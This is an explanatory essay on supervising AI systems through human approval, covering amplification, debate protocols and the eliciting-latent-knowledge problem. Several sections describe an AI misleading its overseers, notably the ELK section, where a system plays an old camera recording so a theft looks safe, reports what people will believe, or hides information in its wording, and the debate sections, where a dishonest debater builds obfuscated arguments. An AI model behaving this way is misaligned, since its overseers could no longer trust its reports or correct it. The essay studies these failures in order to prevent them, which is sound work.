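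Skill generalization covers questions that no single expert can answer. One expert may know where a composer was born, and another may know which river runs through that town. The model has to combine the two facts to name the river. This requires knowledge that shares a common structure, and enough examples of combining facts for the model to learn how. With 80,000 such examples, a model answered 34% of these questions correctly, compared with 20% for a simple method that guessed from how often names and relations occurred together. When the model wrote out the intermediate step, it answered over 60% correctly. Writing out the step reduces the problem to skill selection, because each fact is known by an expert in the data.

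The researchers designed the experts' errors to suit each route, so the results show what is possible, but not how much of it human writing allows. The requirements for each route are still useful for thinking about training on approval. If contractors rate whatever arrives next, they supply votes, but a lawyer's opinion of a contract counts no more than a chemist's. For skill selection, developers have to send contracts to lawyers, or otherwise arrange for people to judge more of what they understand. Abreu and colleagues note that their framework leaves out skill discovery, in which a model learns something that is not in the data and does not follow from combining what is.

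### Why predicting a person can be harder than being one

Averages and votes explain how a model can be more reliable than its sources. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for his early warnings about advanced AI, gives a reason it might also become more intelligent than they are. GPTs are language models trained to predict the next piece of a text. Yudkowsky was answering people who thought such a model could never be smarter than the writers it learned from.

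Suppose a web page lists large numbers, each followed by its two prime factors. The author could easily produce each entry by multiplying two primes, but a model that reads the product first has to factor it to predict what comes next, which is far harder. Similarly, a scientist writing up an experiment copies down the results, but a model predicting the results section has to anticipate how the experiment turned out. Authors also spend hours on passages that a model has to predict as it goes along.

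Predicting a person's mistake takes more skill than making it. To foresee a slip in a calculation, an observer must understand both the calculation and the person doing it. Yudkowsky compares this observer to an actress who plays you so well that she makes your mistakes. Her performance would not be evidence that she is as error-prone as you are.

The argument shows that training on prediction keeps rewarding improvement beyond human ability, but not that a particular model will improve that far. Some commenters on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* objected that no realistic model could predict text well enough for the hardest examples to matter. Another disputed Yudkowsky's remark that the task is harder than being a human, arguing that human brains also learn by predicting sensory input, a task with no upper limit either. Yudkowsky replied that he had meant only to rebut the claim that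 imitation caps a model's ability at the level of the text it imitates.

A system trained on approval still has to predict the judge's opinion, even when the judge is wrong. To predict in a second how Hugh would rate a chess move after three hours of study, Arthur may need to be a very good chess player. But when Arthur can tell that Hugh would misjudge a move, his better understanding only makes him more certain of the mistaken rating Hugh will give.

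### A better predictor also predicts the mistakes

This is the main objection to relying on a model of a judge. Goldberg's paper quotes a version of it from the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser, who warned in 1965 that if judges share a misconception about the value of some piece of information, a model of them will misuse that information too.

Yudkowsky applied the objection to AI in *AGI Ruin* (2022), his list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He points out that people's errors are regular enough to predict, so a model that predicts human ratings as well as possible must give higher scores to work that exploits those errors. He regards this as a fact about the ratings, which a better learning algorithm cannot change. *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* quotes the passage in full.

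Training a model to predict teachers' marks also teaches it their systematic errors. Suppose teachers mark neatly written essays half a point too high on average, with random error that has a standard deviation of 1. A model that gave every neat essay its true quality would predict the marks with a mean squared error of 0.5² + 1² = 1.25. A model that added the undeserved half point would have an error of 1. Training therefore favours the second model, and more marks make its advantage clearer.

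A model can therefore assess quality more accurately because it predicts the judge less accurately. For example, a model given only the typed text of essays cannot learn directly to reward neat handwriting, so it could avoid an error that teachers make even after careful thought. It would then beat the teachers' considered judgement (sense 3) without any external check on its verdicts. However, someone must first suspect the bias and be able to hide its cause from the model. Nobody can hide the length of an answer, for instance, from a model that has to read it. It takes experiments to find out whether strong models reproduce the errors of weaker supervisors in practice.

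People disagree about how much harm such errors do. In the dialogue that quotes Yudkowsky's passage, one participant asks why a reward model that is slightly wrong in a predictable direction should cause a catastrophe instead of a modest loss. The other replies that an approximation is fine if it is roughly right everywhere, but human ratings are wildly wrong about some things.

A rater's average error can be misleading, because a system that seeks high scores does not choose at random. Suppose a rater judges 990 of 1,000 holiday plans correctly and overrates the other ten by 5 points on a 10-point scale. Her average error is only 0.05 points, but if the plans are of similar quality, the highest-rated one will almost certainly be among those ten.

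The second participant gives a real-life example of the problem. Queues might take up 95% of a visitor's day at a theme park but only about 30% of their memory of it, so their rating that evening would be a poor measure of how most of the day felt. A system that predicted such ratings perfectly would keep recommending the park.

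## The view that AI help can raise the approver's competence

In *Approval directed agents*, Christiano suggests addressing Hugh's mistaken ratings by improving Hugh's judgment in stages, with help from Arthur, the system Hugh is training. Arthur could advise Hugh while he rates actions, help him design a better way of rating, or oversee a more powerful successor.

On this view, Hugh only has to stay ahead of the system he is training now, and he can use earlier systems to help him judge it. Suppose that Hugh can judge work up to difficulty level 5 on his own, and that an assistant always lets him judge work one level harder than the assistant can do. He first trains an assistant to level 5. With its help he can judge level 6, so he trains a second assistant to that level, uses it to judge level 7, and so on. He can continue this way even though he still can't judge anything above level 5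 on his own.

Christiano expects this to work if simple overseers approve of moving to more powerful ones and can recognise which changes are improvements. Recognising improvements may be hard. If Hugh mistakes bad advice for good at level 6, he trains the next assistant on his mistake, and that assistant helps him judge level 7.

### Iterated amplification

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, turned the idea into a training procedure. It needs a person, H, and a model, X, that answers questions. One round has four steps:

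1. H receives a question and writes a subquestion whose answer would help.
2. A copy of X answers the subquestion. H can then ask more, taking the earlier answers into account.
3. H combines the answers into an answer to the original question.
4. Training adjusts X to give this combined answer directly when it receives the original question.

The next round uses the improved X. The first three steps are amplification, because H with several copies of X can answer harder questions than either could alone. The fourth step is distillation, which trains one fast model to reproduce the slower team's answers. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) calls this version imitative amplification because X learns by imitating the team.

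At first X answers at random, so H can rely only on what H already knows. X learns to copy H's simple answers. H can then give X the simple parts of slightly harder questions, and X learns the answers to those harder questions.

One puzzle in the experiments shows how much X's help can extend what H can do. A table maps each of 64 items to another item, and the task is to find where an item ends up after a given number of moves. H can look up single moves, so H can answer questions about two moves without help. Once X has learned to do this, H answers a question about four moves by asking X where the item is after two, and then where that item goes after two more. Five doublings lead from one move to 32, and at each stage H only has to pass one answer on to the next question.

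H is still necessary because nothing else in the procedure defines a good answer. X learns that standard from how H splits questions and combines the replies.

### One question split into its parts

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei give the example of choosing between two designs for a city's public transport. Human opinion may be far from the best guide, and data on how a design turns out would take ten years to arrive. H could split the question like this:

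- **Which design is more useful?**
  - Which needs does each serve well or badly? Pick out particular routes and groups of passengers, decide what matters most to each (such as reliability or cost), and assess both designs on it.
  - How many people can it carry, and how many will use it? Measure current travel, correct the figures, extend the trends, and check capacity on the main routes and at bottlenecks.
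  - How well will it run? Estimate breakdowns and delays, and compare speeds, waiting times and the cost of getting from the last stop to the destination.
- **Which design costs less?**
  - What are the costs other than money? Consider the landscape, the use of space, disruption during building and maintenance, and the social consequences.
  - What will construction cost? Find similar projects, look up their costs, and work out how this one differs.
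  - What will maintenance cost? Estimate each category separately and compare similar projects.
  - How should costs now count against costs later? Look at interest rates, at what the money could earn elsewhere, and at how much people prefer to have benefits sooner.
- **What could go wrong with either design?** List the risks so that H can examine each more carefully.

Someone can look up what a similar tram line cost, but higher-level questions require the human, H, to make value judgements, such as how much extra delay is acceptable for a cheaper system. The AI, X, is supposed to learn these judgements at the same time as it learns to forecast costs.

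In each round, H splits a question only once, and copies of X answer the parts as well as they currently can. The smaller questions appear elsewhere in the training data, where H splits them in turn. If H asks ten subquestions at each of four levels, the final answer draws on answers to up to 10,000 questions at the lowest level. Christiano and colleagues describe the ideal result as a model that approximates an exponentially large team of copies of H. The model doesn't have to keep the team's structure and may instead learn shortcuts that treat the problem as a whole.

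### What the 2018 experiment found

The researchers trained a transformer, the kind of neural network behind current language models, on five puzzles. Besides following the table of moves, it had to evaluate chains of variable definitions, add up a function's values over inputs that matched a pattern, find distances in a network, and find the label attached to a group of connected points. A hand-written program split the questions in place of the human. The puzzles grew from size 8 to size 64 as X improved.

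X learned all five puzzles. It needed at most modestly more training steps than the same kind of model trained directly on correct answers, and about twice as much computation per question. Direct training used tens of millions of correct answers. Amplification called the hand-written program only 6,000 to 24,000 times per puzzle, because a second model learned to imitate the program and did most of the splitting.

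The result shows that a model can learn to answer questions its supervisor could not answer directly, without receiving a correct answer from outside. Such a model exceeds its supervisor in sense 1, and also in sense 2 if a quick judgement means one made without help. The result is not evidence that a model can exceed its supervisor in sense 4, because the program's rules, applied for long enough, define the answers X learns.

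Every puzzle also had a known, exact way to split it. Christiano and colleagues say the experiments provide no evidence about whether people can split interesting real tasks.

### Skill that does not split

An experienced nurse may sense that a patient is getting worse before any single measurement looks alarming. She may be right nine times in ten and still be unable to give an argument that a layperson could check. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) think that experts can often be justifiably 90% confident in an answer without being able to write down, in a reasonable time, steps that justify that confidence to someone without their training. The experts may rely on concepts they trust because of long experience, rather than because they derived them from simpler ones.

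Christiano and colleagues reply that splitting a task only has to help, even if it is inefficient. If ten copies of X do 10% better together than one copy alone, their answer is a useful target for training. They also point to human organisations, which often do far better than individuals despite office politics and conflicting incentives. Copies of X would have neither problem, and could work one after another on a task that people can't do in parallel.

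This reply is stronger for planning a transport system than for the nurse's intuition. An organisation can gain the nurse's skill by hiring her, but a model trained only on the answers of a team without her has no obvious way to acquire it. A model could learn the skill from records of what happened to patients, but those records would be an external check.

A small gain from amplification can also be lost in distillation, when X learns to imitate the team. Suppose amplification raises the score by 10% each round and X loses 3% of the team's score in distillation. The score then rises by 6.7% per round and nearly doubles in ten rounds. If X loses 10% instead, the score falls by 1% per round.

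### Errors that compound

An answer that depends on many others can be wrong because one of them is wrong. Suppose H needs three correct subanswers for every answer, and X is right 99% of the time on the simplest questions. If errors are independent and nobody catches them, accuracy falls to 97% one level up, 91% two levels up, 76% three levels up and 44% four levels up.

The 2018 experiment showed a mild version of this. At each level, the team was slightly less accurate than X was on the level below, and X was always slightly less accurate than the team it imitated. Extra checks can limit these errors. For example, in the puzzle about distances in a network, the program collected two suggestions for the first step of a route, tested whether each was possible, and took the one that seemed to lead closer to the destination. When answers contradicted each other, it could return a question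 mark instead of passing on a guess. But such checks miss any misconception that every copy of X shares.

Researchers have also tried splitting tasks among people, which the organisation Ought called factored cognition. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) defines this as dividing a difficult task into subtasks, each of which a person can solve in a manageable time. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) summarises a 2020 trial by William Saunders and colleagues in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their opinions of individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable. More judges per step would reduce that variation, but would not help with a step that looks sound to nearly everyone who sees it without the rest of the argument.

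### Recursive reward modelling

Jan Leike and colleagues proposed a related method in 2018, recursive reward modelling, which keeps the person in the role of judge. A developer uses RLHF to train assistants on tasks that people can evaluate, then has those assistants help people evaluate a harder task. The developer trains a reward model on these assisted judgements and uses it to train the next system. For example, a person judging a long novel could have one assistant summarise the plot and another look for contradictions between chapters. Unlike in imitative amplification, where X copies answers that the team wrote, X can find an answer that nobody on the team would have written, as long as the team approves of it. X can also find answers that exploit the team's mistakes, so the method has the same problems as ordinary reward models.

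### Debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed having the helpers compete. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), they describe a game with these rules:

1. Two AI systems, Alice and Bob, receive the same question.
2. Each gives an answer. They may give the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and decides who gave the most true and useful information.
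5. Training rewards the winner and penalises the loser by the same amount.

After training, users can skip the debate and just ask for an answer.

Suppose two debaters, Alice and Bob, argue before a judge about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge may have known nothing about passports at the start, but each debater had a reason to mention whatever would hurt the other's answer.

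Alice and Bob don't list every advantage of both places. If Alice switches from Alaska to Hawaii halfway through, she loses, because she has conceded that Bob's answer beat her first one. The exchange therefore follows a single line through an enormous tree of possible arguments. If both debaters play well, that line contains the best attack on each answer and the best defence against it. Irving and colleagues base their hopes on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

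### Why one disputed step can settle a long argument

There are 78,498 prime numbers below one million. Suppose Alice claims there are 78,499, and the judge has time to test one number but not a million.

Alice has to say how many primes lie in the lower half of the range and how many in the upper half. Her two figures must add up to her false total of 78,499, so at least one is wrong. Bob picks a wrong one, and Alice has to split that half in the same way. After about 20 splits, she is making a false claim about a single number. The judge only has to check the addition at each split and test that one number. If Alice had given the correct total, she could have given correct figures at every split, and Bob would have had no wrong figure to pick.

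The judge trusts neither debater here. But Bob has to know which half is wrong, and working that out is generally as hard as counting the primes himself.

### The PSPACE theorem

Irving and colleagues used complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them, to describe how much a judge can gain from debate. They replaced the human judge with an algorithm, H, that answers yes or no in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, such as the square or cube. In the table, q is the question, ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every".

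| What the judge does | Formula | Class of problems | Comparable training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers alone | H(q) | P | Learning from people's answers |
| Checks a proposed answer | ∃x H(q, x) | NP | Reinforcement learning from judgements |
| Hears an answer and one objection | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) | Σ₂P | A two-round game |
| Hears a longer exchange, of polynomial length | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) | PSPACE | Debate |

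In the third row, Alice wins if she can find a statement x that convinces the judge whatever Bob says in reply.

PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is counting primes, because a program can test the numbers one by one and store only the running total. Another is finding perfect play in a game like Go with a limit on the number of moves.

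The theorem states that for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for whom optimal play in a debate of polynomial length gives the right answer. This follows because every problem in PSPACE can be written in the form shown in the last row, which is a standard result. If the formula is true, Alice can always make a statement that keeps it true whatever Bob does, and if it is false, Bob can always reply in a way that keeps it false.

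The table also gives a more exact version of the ceiling argument. An approver who rates finished answers can reliably reward only those she can check. If she sees answers attacked and defended in a debate, she can also reward some correct ones that she couldn't have checked alone. Those answers exceed her in sense 4 only when she sees them without the debate.

In theory, amplification can solve the same class of problems, because PSPACE also consists of exactly the problems that a computer can solve by splitting them repeatedly to a polynomial depth. In practice, debate requires less of the person. To find the best of 1,000 holiday destinations by comparing pairs, amplification has to halve the list about ten times. In a debate, Alice names a destination and Bob only has to name a better one.

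*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) adds that the judge needn't read the whole debate. For any problem that an efficient debate can decide, the judge needs to check only about log n places in the transcript, where n is the size of the problem. Doubling the size therefore adds only a roughly constant number of places to check.

Irving and colleagues present the theorem as an analogy and don't expect real systems to solve everything in PSPACE. It assumes the debaters play perfectly with unlimited computing power, and the judge is right about the last step. Human judges may reject a true statement because it contradicts something they already believe. Some conclusions depend on weighing many pieces of evidence together, or on concepts the judge has never encountered. Irving and colleagues think debate works only above some threshold of judging ability, and that experiments are needed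 to find out whether people reach it.

### Obfuscated arguments

Barnes and Christiano tested debate with people as both judges and debaters, using physics questions. They blocked several dishonest tactics. For example, a debater could make a vague statement and decide later what it had meant. They solved this by letting the opponent question a copy of the debater that was saved at the time of the statement and had no access to the rest of the debate.

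They found no solution to another tactic, in which a dishonest debater builds a long argument that contains a fatal mistake, without knowing where the mistake is. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is false but can't find the mistake either.

Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two primes that is extremely hard to factor. The debaters disagree about whether it has any prime factors smaller than itself. A fast test shows that it does, without finding them. The dishonest debater picks a number X and argues that there are no factors below X and none above it. One of these claims must be false, but the honest debater would have to find a factor to know which. Splitting the ranges further only produces more claims that are almost all true.

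A judge might recognize the obfuscated argument in this example because the honest one looks so different. The physics debates were harder to judge. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, someone could construct an obfuscated argument that looked like an honest one for every question they studied. To do this, the debater keeps choosing subclaims that would probably be true if the answer were right and would have about an even chance of being true if it were wrong. After many repetitions, the debater has either a true claim to defend or enough plausible falsehoods to support almost anything.

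Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, and one of them is false. Ten random checks would miss the false step 99% of the time, so they would rarely distinguish this argument from an honest one of the same length. Barnes and Christiano conclude that people can trust a long argument only if the debaters have the resources to search it for mistakes, or if it would hold up despite a few mistakes. They believe many important decisions have no such argument to support them.

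The PSPACE theorem is correct, but it assumes Bob has unlimited computing power to find the false step. Amplification has the same problem, because H can combine a thousand answers without knowing which one is mistaken.

### Doubly-efficient debate

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed debates in which the honest debater needs only polynomial time, not much more than solving the problem would take, even if its opponent has unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays constant however long the task is.

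In one version, Alice writes out her entire argument, Bob points to a step he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. If Alice has drafted a long contract, a person might read only a few sentences of it. Obfuscation no longer works because every step is written in a form that a person could check, and an honest Bob can go through them all.

The main assumption is that such a written argument exists and is short enough for the debaters to produce. If it does, a patient enough person could check it without a debate. The method therefore lets the approver reach something close to her considered judgement with the effort of a quick one. It doesn't let her surpass that judgement, and it doesn't help with the nurse who can't spell out her reasons.

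The researchers also allowed for judges who disagree. Suppose Alice is reviewing studies of whether caffeine helps students learn, and has to leave out those with clear flaws. She estimates that 75% of people would call one study flawed. If Bob objects, several people judge the study, and Alice wins if the share who call it flawed is close enough to her estimate.

This version requires that small changes in people's judgements have only a limited effect on the final result. If the probability of each judgement changes by at most ε, the probability of the final result must change by less than K × ε, for some number K. The number of human judgements required grows with K². For example, a conclusion might hold only if 1,000 separate judgements all come out as yes. If the chance of each yes falls from 100% to 99.9%, the chance of the conclusion falls from 100% to 37%. K is then close to 1,000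 and K² close to a million, so the debate saves no human effort. It saves the most effort when K stays small as the task grows.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens when the judge answers some of the questions incorrectly. Their theorem covers judgements that vary from person to person, but if most people misjudge a certain kind of study, Alice wins by predicting the mistake.

### Prover-estimator debate

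Writing out every step of a large argument may be impractical. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) returned to splitting arguments into parts, but Bob now only has to say how likely each part is to be true instead of finding the false step.

Alice, the prover, divides her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, estimates the probability that each is true. Alice then chooses a subclaim she thinks Bob has misjudged, says whether his estimate is too high or too low, and divides the subclaim further. At the end, a human judges a claim small enough to check. Alice gains if she was right about the direction of Bob's error, and she gains more if the error was larger. She loses if she was wrong.

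In the RSA-2048 example, Bob can say that exactly one of the two claims is false and give each a 50% chance of being true. Alice's conclusion requires both to be true, so he gives it a probability of zero. Alice can gain only if she knows which claim is false.

The same holds for longer arguments. Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and neither debater knows which, so Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. If Alice picks one at random and says 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so on average she gains nothing.

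Bob can't win by doubting everything. Alice also earns rewards when his estimates for the parts don't fit his estimate for the whole, and if he underrates a true subclaim, an honest Alice can pursue it until a person confirms it. The rewards grow each round, so what she gains by exposing his error at the end outweighs what she lost earlier.

The guarantee for an honest Alice depends on two assumptions:

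- She can answer every subclaim in her argument correctly.
- Her argument is stable. If each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρ × ε of being wrong, for some modest number ρ.

Suppose the claim is that most studies of a drug find that it works, and two-thirds of them do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the claim, so ρ = 4 however many studies there are. An argument with ten parts that must all be true has ρ = 10, because if each part failed in a different tenth of cases, the argument would always fail. A long mathematical proof also needs every step to be true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that a proof checker could handle the mathematics while debate handles less exact evidence.

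The protocol rejects arguments that are not stable enough, even when they are correct. The paper treats this as the safe choice, because the protocol can't tell which of these arguments are correct. The guarantee against a dishonest Alice doesn't require stability.

Getting a useful training signal from an argument with d levels takes on the order of ρ^d debates, or about a million when ρ = 4 and d = 10. The bound on the computation Bob needs contains the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in each round. This factor is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten.

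The proof shows that a good enough Bob exists, but it constructs him using the true answers, which nobody has during training. Ordinary training would have to find him some other way. A July 2026 revision of the paper corrects an error in the original main theorem caused by the paper's original definition of stability.

The result removes one advantage that a dishonest debater had over an honest one of similar ability. It does not correct the judge's systematic errors, which the paper lists among the problems for future work.

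### Learning what the judge will accept

These theorems show that good strategies exist. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues argue in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) that the central question should be whether the debaters can learn them. They think AI's main advantage over people is more likely to come from learning facts about the world that people don't know than from raw computation of the kind PSPACE describes. AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, seems to solve problems that are extremely hard in general, probably because it has learned which cases occur in nature.

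In this model, the debaters don't know at the start how the judge decides. For each of a series of questions, they propose an answer, argue about it, and hear the verdict, but they never see the correct answer.

Under these conditions, competing debaters can make more mistakes than cooperating ones. Lechner and colleagues construct an example in which opposing debaters can get half of all answers wrong, however long they train. Cooperating debaters, who choose their arguments to learn as much as possible about the judge, make at most one mistake. In another example, the problem comes from the scoring. Some arguments are irrefutable, so a responder who plans for the worst case expects to lose every round whatever it says. It then has no reason to prefer a good objection to a useless one, and a wrong answer may never be corrected. Scoring the responder only on debates it could have won solves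 the problem in that example.

They also examine a judge who sometimes gives the wrong verdict. Let d be the most mistakes the best learner could be forced to make with a perfect judge, and k the number of wrong verdicts. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the correct answer after each question, k wrong labels eventually add only about k mistakes. In debate, some problems force mistakes proportional to k × d. A judge who is wrong in 1% of debates could therefore produce a system that is wrong far more than 1% of the time, and more training wouldn't close the gap.

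The examples are artificial and don't show how often real tasks behave this way. But they give reason to doubt that a judge who is nearly always right will train a system that is nearly always right.

### A person who makes mistakes while checking

*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) drops the second debater and studies efficient protocols in which a single AI system proves its answer, for tasks that depend on human judgement. Zhang and colleagues point out that formal work of this kind, like the work on doubly-efficient debate, treats human judgements as the definition of correctness. In their own model, the person does the checking and can make mistakes.

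Their example is a conference organiser who wants to know whether an AI-written schedule has any conflicts. She lists every requirement, such as no speaker having overlapping sessions, and checks them at random. If one check fails, she rejects the schedule. She accepts it only after passing enough checks that a bad schedule would probably have failed one.

If the schedule has ten requirements and one is broken, a random check misses the problem 90% of the time. Now suppose that she carries out each check correctly with probability c. If q is the chance that a bad schedule passes a correct check, the chance that it passes her check is at most

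1 − c × (1 − q)

With q = 0.9, she needs 29 passed checks to bring the chance of accepting a bad schedule below 5%, whether c is 1 or 0.99. But when c is below 1, she may also reject a good schedule by mistake at any check. If the AI always supplies the right records, a good schedule is certain to pass all 29 checks when c = 1, but is guaranteed only a 75% chance when c = 0.99. With c = 0.9, she needs 32 checks, and a good schedule's guaranteed chance of passing falls to 3%.

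Splitting a task therefore has a drawback even when every part is simple. Zhang and colleagues show that it can still be worthwhile, because a person may be much more reliable at comparing two times than at reading a whole schedule. In one calculation about multiplying matrices, they assumed how difficult each check would be and found that five small random checks met their standard for both kinds of error, while doing the whole multiplication with the same effort did not. Their simulations used only language models, so they don't show how often a real organiser would make mistakes.

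## The view that strong systems will mislead their approvers

Amplification and debate both end with a person checking something small enough to check. A more pessimistic view is that strong systems will find ways to mislead people into approving their work, and that people won't be able to detect this even with help. Such a system could become far more skilled than its approver while the work she approves gets worse.

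A system can mislead its approver without any wish to deceive her. If some bad work looks excellent to her, training on her approval makes that work more common.

### The guarded diamond

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), illustrates the problem with an imaginary vault.

An AI system guards a diamond with cameras, robot arms and other equipment. One part of the system, the predictor, takes a proposed series of actions and predicts what the cameras would show. People rate the predicted videos, a model learns to predict their ratings, and the system searches for the actions with the best predicted rating.

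People can judge plans well while the plans are simple. In one such plan, a trapdoor opens under a burglar and the diamond stays on its pedestal. But a more powerful search also finds plans too complicated for anyone to follow. Some of these put a fake diamond on the pedestal or stop the camera from showing the room, and the video still looks perfect.

Some invented numbers show how greater skill can then make things worse.

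| Plan | Chance the diamond stays | Chance the video looks right |
|---|---|---|
| Lock the doors | 90% | 90% |
| Lock the doors and trap burglars | 98% | 98% |
| Make the camera play an old recording | 60% | 100% |

Suppose a weak system can only lock the doors, so the diamond stays 90% of the time. A stronger system can carry out all three plans and could keep the diamond safe 98% of the time. But the recording earns the most approval, so training steers the system to that plan, and the diamond stays only 60% of the time. Silver and Sutton's ceiling only keeps a system from doing its best work, but here the stronger system does worse than a weaker one trained the same way.

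### Why a truthful answer and a believable one earn the same approval

An obvious remedy is to ask the system what happened. To predict the video correctly, the predictor must account for the camera playing a recording, so its internal state contains information about the tampering. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training a model to report such information.

A model can have information and still not give it. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* describes a hypothetical language model that completes a sentence about breaking a mirror with seven years of bad luck, because such sentences usually end that way. When asked directly whether this is true, the model calls it a superstition. Its first answer was a good prediction of text, which is what its training rewarded.

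For the vault, developers could add a reporter, a component that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They would train it on situations that people understand, treating people's answers as correct. The reporter could learn to do well in at least two ways. It could become a direct translator, which finds what the predictor has inferred about the diamond and puts it into words, or a human simulator, which predicts what a person would believe after watching the video and gives that as its answer.

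Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* compares the two in a pair of situations that look identical on camera.

| What happened | What the video shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond is safe | The diamond on its pedestal | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| Someone stole it and hacked the camera | The diamond on its pedestal | "No" | "Yes" |

People can't use the theft to teach the reporter honesty if they don't know it happened. They would label "yes" as the correct answer and mark the truthful reporter wrong.

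Let t(x) be the true answer in situation x and h(x) the answer a person would give. Training compares the reporter's answer with h(x), the only answer available. The human simulator gives h(x), so it always agrees. The direct translator gives t(x), so it agrees whenever the person is right. If developers train only on situations in which people are right, both reporters score perfectly, and more data of the same kind will never distinguish them.

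If people are sometimes wrong in a consistent way, the human simulator matches their answers better than the translator does. Suppose the data contain 10,000 answers, 50 of them wrong because people believed a doctored video. The simulator can match all 10,000, while the translator matches 9,950. Careless slips would not give the simulator this advantage, since neither reporter could predict them.

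Yudkowsky's argument about learnable errors applies to the vault because people's trust in a convincing video is a systematic error that a good predictor of their answers will learn. A more capable reporter would be better at locating the diamond, but it would also be better at predicting what people will believe, and training on their answers rewards only the second skill when the two conflict.

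A reporter can also go wrong without simulating a human. *Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* points out that many reporters could answer every training question correctly by reasoning in their own way, then fail on questions that people can't check. Developers who could detect human simulation would still have to rule out these reporters.

### Whether the honest reporter is simpler

When several solutions fit the training data equally well, developers can favour the simplest by penalising complexity. This might favour honesty, because a human simulator needs a working model of how people interpret evidence, which sounds complicated. If the predictor keeps track of the diamond's position in some recognisable form, a direct translator only has to find it and read it off.

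But the predictor may represent the world in a way that has little in common with human concepts. If it tracks billions of particles, the translator would have to pick out the ones that make up the diamond and tell whether someone had swapped them for glass. That could take a more complicated program than a model of a person looking at a screen.

For example, if modelling a person takes a million parameters, a penalty on size favours the honest reporter when translation takes 100,000 parameters and the human simulator when it takes ten million. A penalty on computing time can also favour the human simulator, because an honest answer might require reading much of the predictor's state, while a person's belief might depend on a few seconds of video.

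ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* calls the difference between the two ways of representing the world an ontology mismatch, and sets no limit on how large it can be. If predictors' concepts become less like ours as the predictors become more powerful, translating between them will get harder, while people will stay as easy to model as before. If powerful predictors instead come to use concepts much like ours, honesty could remain the simpler solution. The thought experiment can't settle which will happen, because that depends on real networks.

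### Attempts to separate the two reporters

Developers could also look for training cases that the human simulator gets wrong. One person could operate the vault and try to fool others who see only the video. The operator would know what really happened and could label the case "no" even when the watchers believed the diamond was safe. Training would then penalize a reporter that imitated the watchers.

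However, the reporter might instead learn to simulate a cleverer person, who would see through every trick the operator had thought of but miss tricks that only the predictor had discovered. AI assistants could help the operator think of more tricks, and would have to explain them in terms a person could understand. That might take more computation than training the predictor did.

ARC expects that people could understand the relevant facts with enough time and help, but considers cases in which they run out of computing budget first. In those cases, the vault would fool Hugh, though he would catch it if he had unlimited time and help. Christiano's approval-directed agent aims at considered judgement for this reason, but its training can only use judgements that someone has actually made.

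Waiting for the consequences may not help either. In another of ARC's cases, the system has switched the cameras and robot arms from the real vault to a convincing simulation, so nothing anyone does afterwards reveals the theft. Silver and Sutton's grounded rewards would then come from the simulation too.

In early 2022, ARC held a contest for ways to train an honest reporter. It received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000 in prizes and honourable mentions. One idea was that training could penalise reporters whose answers change abruptly when the world has hardly changed. In the example, a burglar steals a diamond and puts a screen showing the untouched room in front of the camera. The screen takes a second to go up on the first attempt, half a second on the next, and less each time until it goes up between two frames on the tenth. An honest reporter would give similar answers about the ninth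 and tenth attempts, but a human simulator would report a theft in the ninth and a safe diamond in the tenth.

The Alignment Research Center answered with the example of a predictor that stores its model of the world as sentences. Adding the word "not" to a sentence barely changes the text but completely changes its meaning, so an honest reporter's answers would also change abruptly.

Other contestants proposed rewarding a reporter if a second AI could use its answers to reconstruct the predictor's internal state. A dishonest reporter could pass this test by hiding information in its choice of words. If developers stopped it from choosing its wording, it could hide information in its answers to questions people can't check, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon.

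ARC gave its larger prizes to ideas that survived all the counterexamples it had already published, even if ARC then thought of a new counterexample. ARC suspects that better data alone can't solve the problem and that training will have to take account of the model's internal structure as well as its answers.

These counterexamples are worst cases, and ARC acknowledges that they may never come up in practice. A counterexample shows that a training method isn't guaranteed to work, but not how often a real network would become a human simulator. The thought experiment is therefore much stronger evidence that strong systems *could* mislead their approvers than that they *will*.

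### Yudkowsky's objection to act-based agents

Christiano counts approval-directed agents among what he calls act-based agents, which choose each action according to what the user would want them to do now instead of pursuing a distant goal. He thinks such agents can tolerate large errors in their model of the user. Even a very rough model predicts that people don't approve of actions that kill them, and a somewhat better one predicts that they would like the agent to ask questions and avoid manipulating them. The user's answers can then correct the remaining mistakes.

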